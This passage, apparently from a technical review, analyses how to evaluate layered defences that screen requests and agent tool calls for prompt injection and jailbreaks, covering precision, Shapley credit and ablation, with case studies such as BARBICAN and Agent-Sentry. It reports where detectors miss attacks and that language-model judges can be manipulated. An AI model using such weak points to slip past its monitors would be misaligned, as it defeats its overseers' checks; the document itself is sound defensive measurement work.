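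Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş give several other reasons for caution. Each of the four malicious frames contains its own attack phrase, and no benign text appears in any of them. A rule that checked only the opening words would catch 72.8% of the attacks with no false positives. The developers had also set the thresholds on this corpus, and 27% of its records are extra copies of other records.

All 23 wrongful blocks behind the 1.51% false-positive rate came from an output guard, a keyword filter meant to check the model's answers for leaked passwords and keys. The corpus contains no answers, so the pipeline gave the guard the first 100 characters of each request instead. The guard wrongly blocked several of these, including a question about resetting a forgotten password. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often the guard would wrongly block actual answers.

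The guard also blocked four attacks. The remaining 24 blocks came from the rule that blocks high-scoring requests, all within the first 48 requests. The rule blocked nothing afterwards because a component that sets the thresholds changed them after a warm-up period. Twelve of those 24 attacks appeared again later in the run, and the pipeline referred them to a person instead.

The review model also did not clear any requests. It classified 90 of the referred requests as harmless, 57 of them correctly, but a condition in the policy stage stopped it from releasing them. If the policy stage had followed those classifications, it would have prevented 57 false positives and let through 33 more attacks.

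### Labelling a sample of blocks

An operator can estimate precision without knowing the base rate by having people review a random sample of blocked requests and decide which were attacks. Each stage needs its own sample, because a random 100 of the invented pipeline's blocks would include only about 27 from stage C.

Small samples give wide confidence intervals. If reviewers examined 100 of A's blocks and found 83 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for A's precision would run from 74% to 89%. (This is a Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that the CASCADE audit also uses.) If both kinds of error are equally bad, halting at A requires a precision of at least 82%, so reviewers could not tell from this sample whether halting is worthwhile. They would need to label roughly 1,900 blocks, just over three days' worth, to distinguish A's true precision from 82%.

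Labels can also be wrong. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş took theirs from the source collections without checking them independently. When they read eight of the pipeline's apparent false positives, one was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, which the pipeline was right to flag. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the corpus's labels do not cover. They note that two problems in eight records are too few to estimate a rate.

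Two reviewers should label each request separately, without knowing the pipeline's verdict. Shire and Kim had two annotators do this for their harmless prompts, and the annotators largely confirmed the original labels. Mixing some allowed requests into the sample helps hide the verdict.

The percentage on which reviewers agree can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. If a quarter of C's blocks are attacks, two reviewers who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree 62% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieve. Agreement of 80% would give

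(0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47

which is less than half the possible improvement.

Some disagreements between reviewers come from a vague policy rather than carelessness. With the request for a password stealer for a novel, for example, the two reviewers may disagree about how much working code a novelist can ask for. In such cases, the operator can report precision as a range. If the reviewers agree that 75 of 100 blocks were attacks and 12 were benign, but disagree on the other 13, precision is between 75% and 88%.

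Using a language model to label the sample is cheaper, but the model may make the same mistakes as a similar model in the pipeline. Privacy rules can also limit which requests the operator may examine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes using a model to grade sessions flagged by the company's safety systems, but only sessions from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Those customers may not be typical of all customers.

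### Why appeals give the wrong answer

Counting successful appeals takes less work than labelling a sample, but most wrongly refused users may rephrase the request or leave instead of appealing. The invented service refuses 594 legitimate users and 850 attackers each day. If 10% of those legitimate users and 2% of those attackers appealed, reviewers would receive about 76 appeals and uphold 59.

Of the 1,444 blocks, 41% are mistakes. Dividing the upheld appeals by all blocks would give 4%, and dividing them by the number of appeals would give 78%. To correct either estimate, an operator would need to know how often each group appeals, which would require a labelled sample of blocks anyway.

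Appeals are still useful for finding specific faults, such as a pattern that blocks everyone who mentions a certain product. But users can't appeal blocks they don't see, as when a check removes a document that an agent retrieved.

### What zero observed errors prove

If a test finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. One test of a defence for an AI tutor found no false positives in 111 benign queries, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.7%. At that rate, the invented service would make more than 2,600 wrongful blocks a day.

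The minimum precision that can be inferred from an error-free sample depends on whether the sample contains blocked requests or benign ones. If reviewers examine 100 of A's blocks and find no mistakes, A's precision is at least 97%. If A instead blocks none of 100 benign requests, its false-positive rate could still be 3%. With 50% recall and a base rate of 1%, its precision could then be as low as 14%.

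One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. They calculated an upper limit of 0.4% for its false-positive rate, which means its precision could be as low as 77% at a base rate of 2%, or about 14% at a base rate of 0.1%. These limits apply only to sessions like those in the test, because the detector had learned to recognise wording left by the program that generated the data. On sessions from another benchmark, it did no better than chance.

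### Figures from live systems

The share of early blocks that are correct varies from system to system. It depends on the detector, the threshold, the stage's position, the mix of benign requests and, above all, the base rate of harmful requests, which operators rarely know.

Published figures from live traffic rarely show what share of early blocks are true positives. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report a 0.05% flag rate for Constitutional Classifiers++, but that rate is compatible with any precision.

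In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier approves the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic describes a fast first stage that answers yes or no with a single token, and a second stage that reasons at length about the actions the first one flags. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that in Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5%, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. If nearly all the calls were harmless, blocking every call the first stage flagged would have wrongly stopped about 850 of them, instead of about 40 with both stages.

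These rates do not show how many blocks were correct, because the share of harmful actions in the traffic is unknown. besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes the calls as internal requests, so the traffic may also be unrepresentative. The article also reports that the full pipeline missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

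*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates and stating the assumption behind each figure. With auto mode's 83% recall and 0.4% false-positive rate, about 68% of blocks would be correct if 1% of actions were harmful, 17% if 0.1% were, and 2% if 0.01% were.

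## How halting decides which stage gets the credit

A pipeline that stops at the first block logs only one stage for each attack. In the invented example, all three stages would detect 350 of the 1,000 daily attacks, but the log lists all 350 under A because A runs first. The number of attacks listed under a stage, its first-catch count, depends on the stage's place in the order as well as on how well it detects attacks.

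### The same detectors in six orders

| Order | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 500 | 250 | 100 | 850 |
| A, C, B | 500 | 50 | 300 | 850 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 650 | 100 | 850 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 650 | 160 | 850 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 50 | 710 | 850 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 100 | 710 | 850 |

*Invented example: first-catch counts in every possible order.*

The total stays at 850 because any stage's block is final and no stage's verdict depends on the order. But the number credited to B ranges from 50 to 650 depending on the order, without any change to B. In the service's order, C takes 800 ms per request and is credited with only 100 attacks. An operator looking for a stage to cut would probably choose C, although it detects more attacks than either of the others.

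If the stages run in parallel, the credit goes to whichever finishes first, so the counts favour fast detectors and can shift with server load.

A stage's count can also change because of work on a different stage. Suppose the operator adds patterns to A that catch 100 of the 200 attacks that only B and C detected before. A's count rises from 500 to 600 and B's falls from 250 to 150. B works as before and the pipeline still stops 850 attacks, but a chart of daily blocks makes A look a fifth better and B two-fifths worse.

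A stage sometimes gets credit for blocks that its detector did not cause. BARBICAN, a gateway for AI agents' tool calls, blocks any request that its stages leave unresolved. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that this default, rather than the neural classifier, was the largest source of the correct detections credited to the classifier's tier.

### Four measures of the same attacks

Let v(S) be the number of attacks that at least one stage in the set S detects, and let N be the set of all stages. Four measures of stage i's contribution are:

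- **First-catch count:** v(i and the stages before it) − v(the stages before it)
- **Standalone detections:** v(i alone)
- **Unique catches:** v(N) − v(N without i)
- **Shapley value:** the average number of detections that i adds to the stages before it, over all possible orders

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-catch count (order A, B, C) | 500 | 250 | 100 | 850 |
| Standalone detections | 500 | 650 | 710 | 1,860 |
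| Unique catches | 40 | 50 | 100 | 190 |
| Shapley value | 211.7 | 291.7 | 346.7 | 850 |

*Invented example: four measures of each stage's contribution.*

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (2016), applied it to sets of programs with different strengths. They point out that a standalone score is what a member adds when it joins first, and a removal loss is what it adds when it joins last. For A, these are the 500 and the 40 in the table of orders. The Shapley value takes all six orders into account:

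(500 + 500 + 100 + 40 + 90 + 40) / 6 = 211.7

In a log of early blocks, the first stage therefore gets credit for everything it detects, and the last stage only for what all the earlier stages miss. A's 500 is the highest count it could have in any order, while C's 100 is the lowest it could have. To compare them fairly, the operator needs the verdicts that the early blocks prevented, which it can collect by running the skipped checks on a sample of requests.

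### Splitting each attack equally

With those verdicts, the operator can calculate Shapley values without listing every order. Suppose k stages would detect a particular attack. In a random order, each of the k stages has the same chance of coming before the other k − 1 and getting the credit. The stages that would miss the attack make no difference. Each detecting stage therefore receives 1/k of the attack:

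- A: 350/3 + 50/2 + 60/2 + 40 = 211.7
- B: 350/3 + 50/2 + 200/2 + 50 = 291.7
- C: 350/3 + 60/2 + 200/2 + 100 = 346.7

The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and shares from separate games can be added together. *Compositional RL* (2026) lists these conditions and uses the Shapley value to measure what a language model adds to a group of models. If we treat each attack as a separate game worth one detection, the conditions lead directly to the equal split.

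The shortcut works only if each stage returns the same verdict whichever other stages are running. Otherwise, the operator has to test every combination of stages and use the general formula:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of stages, |S| is the number of stages in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. With three stages, the weight is 1/3 for what a stage adds on its own, 1/6 for what it adds to each of the other two separately, and 1/3 for what it adds to both together. Testing every combination takes seven runs for three stages and 1,023 for ten.

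### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the operator wants to know.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which stage acted on this request, and how much traffic did it keep from the next one? | First-catch count |
| Which stage should the service keep if it can afford only one? | Standalone detections |
| What would the service lose by switching off one stage? | Unique catches |
| How should the total be divided among teams or suppliers? | Shapley value |

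Unique catches are the natural guide to cutting a single stage, but they don't account for removing several at once. Removing both A and B would lose 140 detections, but their unique catches total only 90. The other 50 are attacks that A and B both detect and C misses.

Duplicate detectors are the extreme case. Fréchette and colleagues note that a very important program seems to contribute nothing if an identical copy is also in the set. If the invented service ran C and a copy of C, neither would have any unique catches. The operator could safely remove either one, but removing both would let through 100 more attacks.

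Under the Shapley value, the two copies of C would together get credit for 448 attacks, compared with 347 for the original alone. The combined credit for A and B would fall by the same amount, and the pipeline would block no more attacks than before. If a service paid its suppliers by Shapley value, one of them could earn more by selling it the same detector twice. The Shapley value also doesn't predict the effect of changing the pipeline. A's Shapley value is 212, but removing A would let only 40 more attacks through.

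In the invented example, every measure except the first-catch count ranks the stages C, B, A, but these measures don't always agree. Fréchette and colleagues analysed a 2014 competition for programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. In one track, 33 programs faced 300 problems. The program that solved the most, 208, had the second-highest Shapley value. The program with the highest Shapley value solved 206, all of which at least one other program also solved. Many of those were problems that most other programs failed to solve, so it would have been valuable in a smaller set of programs.

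### Wrongful blocks and running costs

A count of detected attacks ignores what the stage costs. To decide whether to keep a stage, the operator has to compare everything that would change without it. Stage i is worth keeping if

uᵢM > wᵢW + cᵢ

where uᵢ is its number of unique catches, wᵢ is the number of benign requests that only it blocks, and cᵢ is the running cost that removing it would save. M and W are again the costs of a missed attack and a wrongful block.

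| Stage removed | Additional attacks let through | Wrongful blocks avoided | Checking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 to 80 | 5 to 7 minutes |
| B | 50 | 0 to 198 | 77 minutes |
| C | 100 | 297 | 22 hours |

*Invented example: daily effect of removing one stage.*

The wrongful-block counts for A and B are ranges because the example doesn't specify every verdict the later stages would return. C's count is exact because C runs last, so no other stage blocks those 297 requests. Removing A would save less than its 8 minutes of running time, because B and C would have to process some of the requests that A now blocks.

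A has far higher precision than C, but removing A could avoid as many as two wrongful blocks for each additional attack let through, which is close to the three avoided by removing C. Much of A's apparent advantage may therefore come from running first.

At $2 an hour for hardware, C costs 44 cents to run for each attack that only it detects, compared with 5 cents for B and about half a cent for A. If a wrongful block costs $1, C is worth keeping when a missed attack costs more than $3.41, and $2.97 of that comes from wrongful blocks.

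### Agent-Sentry

Published evaluations use several of these measures. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 defences. Researchers had tested three of them by adding stages one at a time, which gives first-catch counts for that order. They had tested others by running each stage alone or removing stages, and only one evaluation covered every combination.

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, credit each layer with the decisions that it settles. Their system protects AI agents from instructions hidden in emails, files and other outside material. It checks each tool call that has lasting effects, such as a payment, in up to three layers:

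1. A classifier looks at where the values in the call came from, for instance the user's request or an outside document. It can allow, block or escalate.
2. An allowlist compares sensitive values, such as account numbers, with those in earlier legitimate runs. It can allow or escalate but never block.
3. A language-model judge decides the remaining cases by comparing the call with what the user asked for.

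| First layer | Settled by layer 1 | Settled by layer 2 | Settled by layer 3 | Attacks blocked by the full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 96.1% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 96.8% |
| Hand-written rules | 54.0% | 15.0% | 31.0% | 95.3% |

*Share of final decisions by layer in Agent-Sentry.*

The judge's share was ten times as large with the hand-written rules because they escalated far more calls. The two rows also seem to use different averages. Sequeira and colleagues describe their overall rates as plain means across seven agents. That fits the second row, but the plain means of their published figures for the trained classifier are 94.5%, 1.1% and 4.3%.

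These shares include decisions to allow as well as decisions to block, so they measure how the layers divided the work. In one version, the second layer settled 15% of decisions even though it cannot block an attack.

Tests of parts of the pipeline give a very different picture of the judge. With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge alone blocked 95.4% of attacks. The first two layers alone, with the trained classifier, blocked 96.3%, counting only the runs that they could settle. Treating those two layers as a single member gives approximate Shapley values:

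- First two layers: (96.3 + 96.8 − 95.4) / 2 = 48.9 percentage points
- Judge: (95.4 + 96.8 − 96.3) / 2 = 48.0 percentage points

The judge made about 3% of the decisions but gets roughly half the credit for blocking attacks. This estimate is rough because the figure for the first two layers leaves out the runs they could not settle. It also depends on the tuned prompt, since the judge alone blocked only 75.5% of attacks with an untuned one.

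The clearest benefit of the first two layers is speed. Sending every action to the judge would add 2.4 seconds to an average run, compared with 0.07 seconds for the full pipeline. The judge alone also let through slightly more legitimate runs (98.0%) than the full pipeline (96.4%). Sequeira and colleagues still advise against relying on the judge alone, because attackers can manipulate language-model judges. Their tests replayed recorded runs, so the attacks could not adapt to the judge.

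### A defence for a programming tutor

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) counts the attacks that each layer of a tutor's defense stops. The attackers are students trying to get complete solutions from a programming tutor. The first layer compares queries with 30 patterns. Other layers isolate the student's code from the tutor's instructions, check the format of the answer and watch for repeated attempts.

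The defence blocked 198 of 369 attacks. The pattern layer blocked 112 of those 198 (57%), and the later layers added the other 86. Because the pattern layer runs first, its first-catch count is the same as the total it would block alone.

The later layers might also have stopped any number of the 112 attacks that the first layer blocked, so the first layer's unique catches could number anywhere from 0 to 112. If each layer's verdicts are fixed, the first layer's Shapley value is between 56 and 112, and the later layers' values total between 86 and 142. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show which side contributed more.

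The pattern layer's share of blocked attacks also depends on who is attacking. Maiorano used a language model to help generate test queries representing five types of user. Based on the published success rates, the layer's share was 77% for people changing careers but only 43% for students facing a deadline.

The layer that watches for repeated attempts blocked nothing because the test sent each query separately, so the zero doesn't measure how well the layer works. Part of its job is to count the other layers' blocks, and that part can't be meaningfully scored on its own. *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* cites a version of the Shapley value, published by Faigle and Kern in 1992, for groups in which some members can join only after others. This version averages only over the permitted orders.

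### A defence for retrieval chatbots

The evaluation that covered every combination of layers, by Ahmed and colleagues, tested their framework for protecting chatbots that look up documents. The first layer screens the user's input, the second labels and scans retrieved text, and the third audits the answer. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71.4% with no defence to 11.3% with all three layers, a reduction of 60.1 percentage points. The published success rates for the other combinations are enough to calculate all four measures.

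| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-catch count | 27.2 | 12.7 | 20.2 | 60.1 |
| Standalone | 27.2 | 19.6 | 32.8 | 79.6 |
| Lost on removal | 11.1 | 15.4 | 20.2 | 46.7 |
| Shapley value | 18.1 | 16.5 | 25.5 | 60.1 |

*Reduction in attack success, in percentage points, calculated from the results of Ahmed and colleagues.*

The input screen scores higher than the second layer on three of the measures, but removing the second layer would do more damage. An operator who had to drop one layer and cared only about attacks should drop the input screen, even though it has the highest first-catch count.

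The layers' combined reduction of 60.1 points exceeds the sum of their individual contributions, as Ahmed and colleagues claim, only if each contribution is measured by the reduction lost when that layer is removed. Those losses add up to 46.7 points, while the reductions from each layer running alone add up to 79.6. If two layers stop the same attack, removing either one loses nothing, so overlap makes the removal losses add up to less than the combined reduction. A combined reduction above that sum can therefore be a sign of redundancy.

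The layers do seem to affect one another, however. The second layer cut attack success by 12.7 points when added to the first, but by 15.4 when added to the first and third together. If each layer caught the same attacks regardless of which others were running, the third could not have increased the second's contribution. Every combination faced the same attacks, so either the layers interact or the models' answers varied between runs. Interaction is plausible because the first layer passes a warning flag to the third, and the second changes the text that the model reads. The equal-split shortcut does not work here, so the Shapley values in the table come from the general formula.

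The false-positive rates are even stranger. The first and third layers together blocked 6.9% of benign queries, but adding the second reduced this to 4.8%. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to the second layer leaving fewer injections for the third to examine. But the rate covers only benign queries, which presumably contained no injections. The test set had 224 benign queries, so the drop amounts to about five queries.

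Taking the rates as published, the same formula divides the 4.8% into 1.6 points for the first layer, almost exactly zero for the second and 3.2 for the third. On the invented service's traffic, the third layer would be credited with stopping about 255 attacks and refusing about 3,200 legitimate requests each day, and the second with stopping about 165 attacks and refusing no additional requests. The second layer also adds the least delay, a median of 11.5 ms, compared with 20.5 ms for the first and 29.2 ms for the third.

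## Testing what a later stage contributes

Engineers usually measure what a stage adds by switching it off and counting the decisions that change. The result is easy to interpret in a gated pipeline. Without stage C in the invented example, every request that now reaches it would go to the main model.

After a later stage is removed from a routed pipeline, the requests that an earlier stage escalated to it still need a decision. The pipeline could allow them all, block them all, or send them to a fallback such as a simpler filter. Each option gives a different count of changed decisions, so the count partly reflects that choice rather than what the removed stage contributed.

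### Four experiments

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş separate four experiments that researchers often group together under the name "ablation":

- **Deletion** switches the stage off. The result mixes the effect of its verdicts with the effect of sending its requests somewhere else.
- **Constant substitution** keeps the stage and all the rules around it, but fixes its verdict to always "malicious" or always "benign". The result depends only on the verdicts.
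- **Repair** corrects a fault in the stage's detector and changes nothing else. It shows whether the pipeline improves when the detector does, but it needs a detector with a fault that someone can fix.
- **Transplant** puts a different detector, already tested elsewhere, in the same position. It answers the same question as repair and works for any stage that has a possible replacement.

### How much a verdict can change

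A late stage's influence has a limit that doesn't depend on how good its detector is. Suppose the forwarding rules stay fixed and a "malicious" verdict always leads to a block. A "benign" verdict releases some requests, but the release rule keeps others blocked. Let B be the requests forwarded to the stage, and let R be the requests in B that a benign verdict would release.

The pipeline blocks every request in B that is outside R, whatever the detector's verdict. Requests outside B never reach the stage. The verdicts can therefore affect only the requests in R, so replacing the detector changes at most |R| decisions. An operator can find R by running the pipeline twice, once with a detector that flags every request and once with a detector that flags none, because the two runs differ on exactly those requests.

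There is a tighter limit on improvement. A stage that always answers "malicious" blocks everything in B, so a real detector can do better only by releasing benign requests. If p is the share of attacks in B, then

possible gain ≤ benign requests in R ≤ (1 − p)|B|

This limits only the gain. A bad detector could release every attack in R, so the possible loss may be much larger.

Ten invented requests, separate from the main example, show how the experiments differ. A late judge receives eight attacks and two benign requests and classifies all ten correctly. Under the release rule, a benign verdict clears a request only if the request received a low score from the earlier stages. Two of the attacks and one of the benign requests received low scores. The fallback is a filter that would block five of the attacks and nothing else.

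| Set-up | Attacks blocked | Benign requests blocked | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge working | 8 | 1 | |
| Judge off, requests allowed | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Judge off, requests sent to fallback | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Judge off, requests blocked | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Verdict always "malicious" | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Verdict always "benign" | 6 | 1 | 2 |

*Ten invented requests: deletion and constant substitution compared with the working judge.*

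Deleting the judge changes nine, four or one of the ten decisions, depending on where the requests go instead. The two constants differ only on the three requests in R. One line of code that always answers "malicious" gets eight of the ten decisions right, and the perfect judge gets nine. An engineer who saw only that deletion can change nine decisions would mistakenly think the judge was indispensable.

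### Three answers for one classifier

The most detailed measurements come from BARBICAN, the fail-closed gateway that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined in late 2026. Its early stages look for known patterns and compare each input with stored texts. Only inputs with middling scores go to its neural classifier. A policy stage then combines the results, and an enforcement step carries out the decision.

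The researchers ran the gateway more than thirty times on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The unmodified gateway blocked 10,084 of the 12,500 attacks (80.7%) and 520 of the 12,500 benign prompts (4.2%), exactly matching an earlier recorded evaluation. Repeat runs on the same machine gave identical decisions, so random variation between runs cannot explain the differences reported below.

The classifier received 7,453 prompts. Switching it off changed 674 decisions if the gateway then treated those prompts as allowed, 135 if it left them to its fallback rules, and 12 if it blocked them all.

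A later enforcement rule blocked 6,767 of the 7,453 "allowed" cases again and released the other 686. The gateway had already been releasing 12 of those, which left 674 changed decisions. All but one concerned attacks, so a conventional test would credit the classifier with 673 detections.

Constant substitution gives a much smaller figure. Compared with the real classifier, the gateway blocked 12 more attacks when the verdict was fixed to "malicious" and 140 fewer when it was fixed to "benign". The two fixed-verdict runs therefore differed on 152 prompts (0.6% of the total), all of them attacks.

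R contained no benign prompts, so on this test set even a perfect classifier in that position could only have matched one that always answers "malicious".

The size of the gap between deletion and substitution also depends on how "limited" releases are treated. BARBICAN gives some releases this label, although the researchers found nothing in the code that restricts them. If an operator blocked those requests instead, deleting the classifier would change no decisions, down from 674, and replacing its output with a constant "benign" would change 12. The classifier would matter even less, but deletion would no longer exaggerate its contribution.

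### A better classifier, the same decisions

The software that splits text into tokens for the classifier was set up for a different family of models, and it inserted "unknown" markers between words. As a result, the classifier scored a random attack above a random benign prompt only 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Correcting the setup raised this to about 86%.

The gateway then caught slightly fewer attacks, losing 48 detections and gaining 7, while its false positives stayed the same. The repaired classifier labeled 2,747 prompts benign, up from 1,342. Most of the prompts it received were attacks, so 93% of those labels were wrong. The gateway acted on only a few of them, and every additional prompt it released was an attack.

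Next, the researchers tried Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier from Meta, in two positions in the pipeline. On the forwarded prompts, it scored a random attack above a random benign prompt 92% of the time, compared with 37% for BARBICAN's own classifier.

| Position of Prompt Guard 2 | Decisions changed | For the better | For the worse | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (control) | | | | 80.67% | 4.16% |
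| Late stage | 16 | 12 | 4 | 80.74% | 4.16% |
| Earlier stage | 1,015 | 577 | 438 | 81.31% | 3.69% |

*Results of transplanting the same classifier into two stages of BARBICAN.*

In the late position, Prompt Guard 2 correctly recognised 202 benign prompts, but the gateway released none of them. In the earlier position, its scores determined which prompts the gateway forwarded, so they could change far more decisions. The net improvement was only 139 decisions, because the scores could also introduce more errors.

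A change of hardware happened to provide similar evidence. When the researchers moved the gateway to a computer with a different processor, 166 of the late classifier's verdicts reversed, but only two final decisions changed, in opposite directions.

The late stage's influence can change, however, when an earlier stage changes. With Prompt Guard 2 already in the earlier position, adding it in the late position as well changed 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse. The earlier stage's new scores satisfied the release rule 735 times, compared with none in the control run. R grew even though the release rule was the same, so an operator who changes an early stage should measure R again.

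### Too few benign requests, or too strict a rule?

One possible reason the late classifier had so little effect is the mix of prompts it received. Attacks made up 96.82% of the review band, compared with 30% of the prompts outside it. The band contained only 237 benign prompts for a better classifier to clear.

The other is the release rule. When the researchers forced a benign verdict on the whole band, one of the rule's conditions rejected 7,441 of the 7,453 prompts. A separate rule for requests with weak remaining evidence released another 140.

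A second set of prompts, taken directly from public collections, helps separate the two explanations. The band was much more balanced in this set, with 323 prompts, of which 44% were attacks and 182 were benign. Prompt Guard 2 recognised 114 of the benign prompts as benign, but the gateway still blocked them all. The release rule alone was enough to prevent the classifier's verdicts from changing the outcome on these prompts.

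This distinction matters in ordinary traffic. BARBICAN's early stages forwarded about 58% of attacks and 1.9% of benign prompts. At the invented service, where 1% of requests are attacks, those rates would put about 577 attacks and 1,877 benign requests in the band each day, so attacks would make up less than a quarter of the band.

If the gateway acted on every benign verdict from Prompt Guard 2 and no later rule intervened, it would release 202 benign prompts and 1,596 attacks on the test set, which is a poor trade. At the invented service, the same rates would release about 1,600 legitimate requests and 128 attacks a day. That would be worthwhile unless a missed attack did more than about 12.5 times as much harm as a wrongful block. A release rule that looks sensible on a balanced test set can therefore be too strict for live traffic.

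If the rule stays as it is, the gateway might as well halt before the classifier. Replacing the classifier's verdict with a constant "malicious" cut average processing time from 89.8 to 34.5 ms and stopped 12 more attacks, with no extra false positives. In the halting rule, b was zero on this test set because the classifier never released a benign request that halting would have blocked.

It is uncertain how far these results apply elsewhere. The researchers tested their own system, and their project's generator produced 82% of the prompts. Only one of the 152 prompts that the late verdict could affect came from a public collection. The generated text is also unusually easy to classify. A simple model given only the first word of each prompt labelled 96.7% of the corpus correctly. On the set taken directly from public collections, BARBICAN blocked 31% of attacks and 18% of benign prompts.

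A fail-closed design also makes this kind of result more likely. If unresolved requests went through by default, a malicious verdict could be all that stopped an attack, and much more would depend on the late classifier. Outsiders can check the published tables against the request logs, but they cannot rerun the system because the researchers are withholding its source code until a thesis is finished.

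### What the outright blocks added

BARBICAN also contains something close to an early block. Its similarity memory compares the words of each input with 118 stored attack patterns. A moderate match sends the input for review, and a strong match blocks it. The memory isn't described in the design documents, but according to the request logs, it acts before the policy stage, and a match can make an input skip the neural classifier.

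The memory blocked 2,132 inputs outright. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed it, the gateway lost 258 detections and avoided 206 false positives, so 464 decisions changed. Without the memory, the gateway would still have blocked at least 1,668 of the 2,132 inputs (78%). The true figure could be higher, because removing the memory also removed the moderate matches, which may account for some of the 464 changes.

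Removing the memory is easier to interpret than removing the classifier. The remaining stages then process as usual the inputs that the memory would have blocked, so the experiment compares blocking at the memory with leaving the decision to the later checks. The later checks would have let through 258 attacks and 206 benign requests that the memory blocked. If missing an attack and blocking a benign request are equally bad, the memory was slightly worth having on the test set.

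In live traffic, the memory's extra detections probably wouldn't justify its false positives. At the invented service, the same rates would mean about 21 extra attacks stopped and 1,630 extra legitimate requests blocked each day, or 79 wrongful blocks for every extra attack stopped. On the test set, the memory accounted for 40% of the gateway's false positives.

Even the small benefit on the test set may be due to chance. 258 decisions got better and 206 got worse. If every prompt counts as independent, a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven 1.8% of the time (McNemar's test, p = 0.018). But many prompts are near-copies of one another, with the same text in a different wrapper or slightly different words. Grouping the near-copies raises p to 0.09, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

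The counts of 258 and 206 are still correct for this corpus. But with the weaker significance, a new set of prompts could easily show no net benefit, or a net loss.

### When a late stage earns its place

A late stage can make a difference if it receives a reasonable mix of requests and the pipeline acts on its verdicts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also tested a cascade built from public classifiers. The late stage again contributed little when the routing concentrated attacks in the review band, but it made a worthwhile contribution when the band was nearly balanced. In the nearly balanced case, deletion and substitution gave roughly the same result.

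Another invented example shows why. The judge receives five attacks and five benign requests, and every benign verdict releases the request. A judge that is always right makes five more correct decisions than a constant "benign" or "malicious" verdict. Switching the judge off and allowing its requests now gives the same results as a constant "benign", and switching it off and blocking them gives the same results as a constant "malicious". Deletion still has two possible meanings, but neither gives the judge credit for another rule's work.

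BARBICAN has a component of this kind. After the policy stage allows a request, the enforcement step can still block it because of warning signs from earlier stages. This step appears in none of the design documents. Switching it off lost 1,146 detections, more than removing any other component the researchers tested, and avoided 75 false positives.

The step received 15,605 requests, of which 23% were attacks. It blocked 1,221, of which 94% were attacks. Blocking the same number at random would have caught about 278 attacks instead of 1,146, so the step clearly did better than chance. In this case, switching the step off left every other rule unchanged, so the researchers could treat the resulting difference as the step's own contribution.

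The effect of deleting a stage is also easier to interpret when every stage runs on every request. The researchers tested LLM Guard, a free package of independent scanners, on the prompts from public collections. The whole package caught 57.9% of attacks and flagged 24.1% of benign prompts.

- Without its prompt-injection classifier, it caught 26.6% of attacks and flagged 23.8% of benign prompts.
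- Without its code scanner, it caught 42.1% of attacks and flagged 11.2% of benign prompts.

Both scanners catch many attacks that the other checks miss, but the code scanner also caused more than half of the package's false positives. It may catch some attacks only because they appear in code, since it flags code whether or not the code contains an attack.

### How researchers usually test stages

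Deletion is by far the more common method. Of the 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed, 16 had evaluations that measured what components contributed by removing them or running them alone. By their reading, only one of the 19 specified where a removed stage's inputs would go.

*ADR* (2026) describes a system that Uber uses to detect attacks on its employees' AI agents. A fast triage stage clears sessions that look obviously harmless and sends the rest to a slower model that can look up source code, company policies and known threats. For the deletion test, the researchers removed triage and sent every session to the slower model.

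Without triage, recall rose from 0.667 to 0.805, and false positives rose from zero to two. The test set had 302 tasks, including 42 attacks. The full system caught 28 of them. The published rates without triage fit 33 detections out of 41 attacks, so one attack was probably missing from that run. Triage therefore seems to have cleared about five attacks that the slower model would have caught, but it reduced the average time per task from 28.1 to 18.5 seconds.

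Because the destination is known, the downside of those early allows is fairly clear. But the test doesn't measure the slower model's own contribution. Measuring that would require fixing its verdict to each possible value in turn, or specifying what should happen to the sessions that triage escalates.

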